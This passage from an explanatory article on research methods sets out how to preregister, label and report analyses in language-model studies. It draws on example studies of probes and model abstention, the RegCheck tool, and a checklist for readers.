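Suppose the researcher had instead registered the rank, predicting that owl would rise among birds in general. With the same numbers, the report would have to begin with "Training did not change owl's rank, so the study did not confirm its prediction." The rise in the share would come later, as a secondary result if the researcher had registered it as one and as an exploratory result otherwise. The abstract couldn't present it as what the study set out to show. The unchanged rank wouldn't prove that training had no effect, because owl's probability rose by 30% without overtaking the bird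 in 39th place.

### From a surprising result to a new study

In that second version, the result for the share is unexpected and warrants its own study. The researcher keeps the share's definition unchanged, including the rival, the accepted spellings and the answer stem, and registers it as the new study's primary measure. The study needs new prompts and newly trained models. The researcher should also plan for a smaller effect, because a result that stood out among several is probably exaggerated. Detecting a rise to 0.56 with the same probability as a rise to 0.62 requires about four times as many trained models.

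If the new study finds a share of 0.55, the researcher reports 0.55 as the confirmed estimate. Averaging it with the original 0.62 would bring back the exaggeration.

Merin did something similar after a registered test failed. The test was meant to detect whether a model had computed a value such as *a* + *b* by comparing how accurately probes could read *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. It failed on a case where the model was about to write the value and so must have computed it. In exploratory work, Merin found that probes could read even random functions of the two numbers with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the accuracies for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* could not differ meaningfully. Merin then designed a new statistic based on how much of the variation in the activations each value explains, and set its pass mark using 420 simulated cases with no computed value.

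Merin tested the statistic on new material only after that. It detected the value in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and gave no false positives in 420 simulations, though it gave one in a later set of 270. Mistral-7B had replaced a smaller Qwen model that solved too few of the problems to count. Merin discloses making the replacement after seeing that result, when the statistic was already fixed.

### Labelling analyses by when they were chosen

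Readers can weigh such results only if the paper shows when the researchers fixed each rule. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) sorts the decisions behind one study by when they were fixed. The study asked models questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise. When given a panel of market indicators, 12 models committed to a forecast in 54.0% of cases, up from 6.5% without it, but the probabilities they stated moved by only about 3 points. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline such questions.

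Merin's appendix labels every analysis. One label is for post-hoc analyses (those the researcher thought of after seeing results) where the researcher wrote down how to interpret the outcome before running the analysis. The table combines the two schemes.

| Label | When the researcher fixed the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before any data | Before collecting the data for that part of the study | Aggarwal chose a truthfulness score and a target of 42 before training any model |
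| Fixed after some data | After seeing earlier data, but before collecting the data the rule applies to | After one training run failed, Aggarwal set a new target for the mix of training prompts, then repeated the run |
| Post hoc, rule written first | After seeing related results, but before running this analysis | Merin wrote down how to interpret a simpler version of the probe before running it |
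| Post hoc | After seeing the result the rule applies to | Aggarwal chose a margin of 5 points for calling two rates equivalent after seeing their difference |

Merin labels pilots separately, since they help design a later test and have no decision rule. Aggarwal also lists two predictions that proved wrong, which a reader couldn't learn from the successful results.

A rule registered in advance can still be a bad one. On Aggarwal's final set of questions, a model that declined everything would have scored 50 and beaten the target of 42. Researchers can catch such problems before registering a threshold by calculating what simple strategies would score, such as always declining or always choosing the first option.

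A post-hoc rule can be acceptable too. After reading the raw replies, Aggarwal noticed that some models wrote "RESPONSE:" where the parser expected "DECISION:". A second parser that accepted both cut one trained model's share of unreadable replies from 13.2% to 0.5%. Aggarwal applied both parsers to every model and published both sets of results, so readers can see how much the second parser changed them.

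### Comparing the registration with the paper

A registration protects readers only if somebody compares it with the paper. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite several studies which found that researchers often depart from their registrations without saying so. They also cite a survey of medical journal reviewers in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. They attribute this to the amount of work the comparison takes.

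The program RegCheck does part of this work. The user chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or sample size. The program retrieves the relevant passages from both documents, and a language model gives a verdict of "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence" and quotes the text it used. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the program, so users should check the quotations before accepting a verdict.

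Their fictional example is a trial of a diabetes drug. The registered primary outcome was the average change in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, but the paper reported the proportion of patients whose level ended below 7.0%. Both outcomes use the same blood tests, so a reviewer could easily miss the switch. In the owl study, it would be just as easy to miss a switch from eagle to another bird, or from the share to the rank. The program also flagged that the trial had enrolled 212 patients instead of the planned 300, which the paper openly attributed to slow recruitment. An expert might accept that deviation, but the undisclosed change of outcome undermines the main claim.

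Many registrations are too vague to check. If the researcher had registered only "the model's preference for owls", the share, the rank and the written replies would all have fit that description.

*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026), a study of text classifiers for Indonesian regional languages, reports a deviation that the researchers made after seeing the results. They found that one model had barely trained when it had 50 examples or fewer, and that its predictions were 99% to 100% identical to those of the untrained version. They excluded those results, disclosed when they had found the problem, and explained that their conclusion didn't change because the model still did worse than its competitor with 500 examples.

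### A checklist for readers

Missing answers and parsing errors are easy to overlook. Rastogi's first parser recorded a rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked. That error would have raised the number of significant differences in the paper from four to six. The readout based on option letters also failed in all 425 cases for a model that always begins by reasoning. In Aggarwal's study, 52.8% of one model's replies to the unanswerable questions were unreadable with the full panel. Counting them as refusals to commit made the model look more cautious than the evidence supported.

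| Item | What to check in the paper |
|---|---|
| Wording | Does it give the full prompts, including any system prompt and answer stem? Does the result hold in other wordings and in both orders? |
| Candidate set | Which answers could the model give, and which did the researchers compare? Who chose the rival, and when? Could the model abstain? |
| Readout | Does the number measure what the abstract claims? If it is a share, margin or rank, how likely was the answer in absolute terms? |
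| Missing answers | How many replies were refusals, cut off or unreadable in each condition? Did the researchers drop them or count them? How often did the parser agree with human readers? |
| All measures tried | Does the paper list every prompt, model and readout, including those from the pilot? Is the main result typical of them? |
| Date of registration | Is the date independently verifiable, and does it precede the data? Does the registration name one primary measure precisely? |
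| Deviations | Does the primary measure in the registration match the main result in the abstract? For each change, does the paper give the reason, say whether the researchers had seen the results, and report the original analysis too? |
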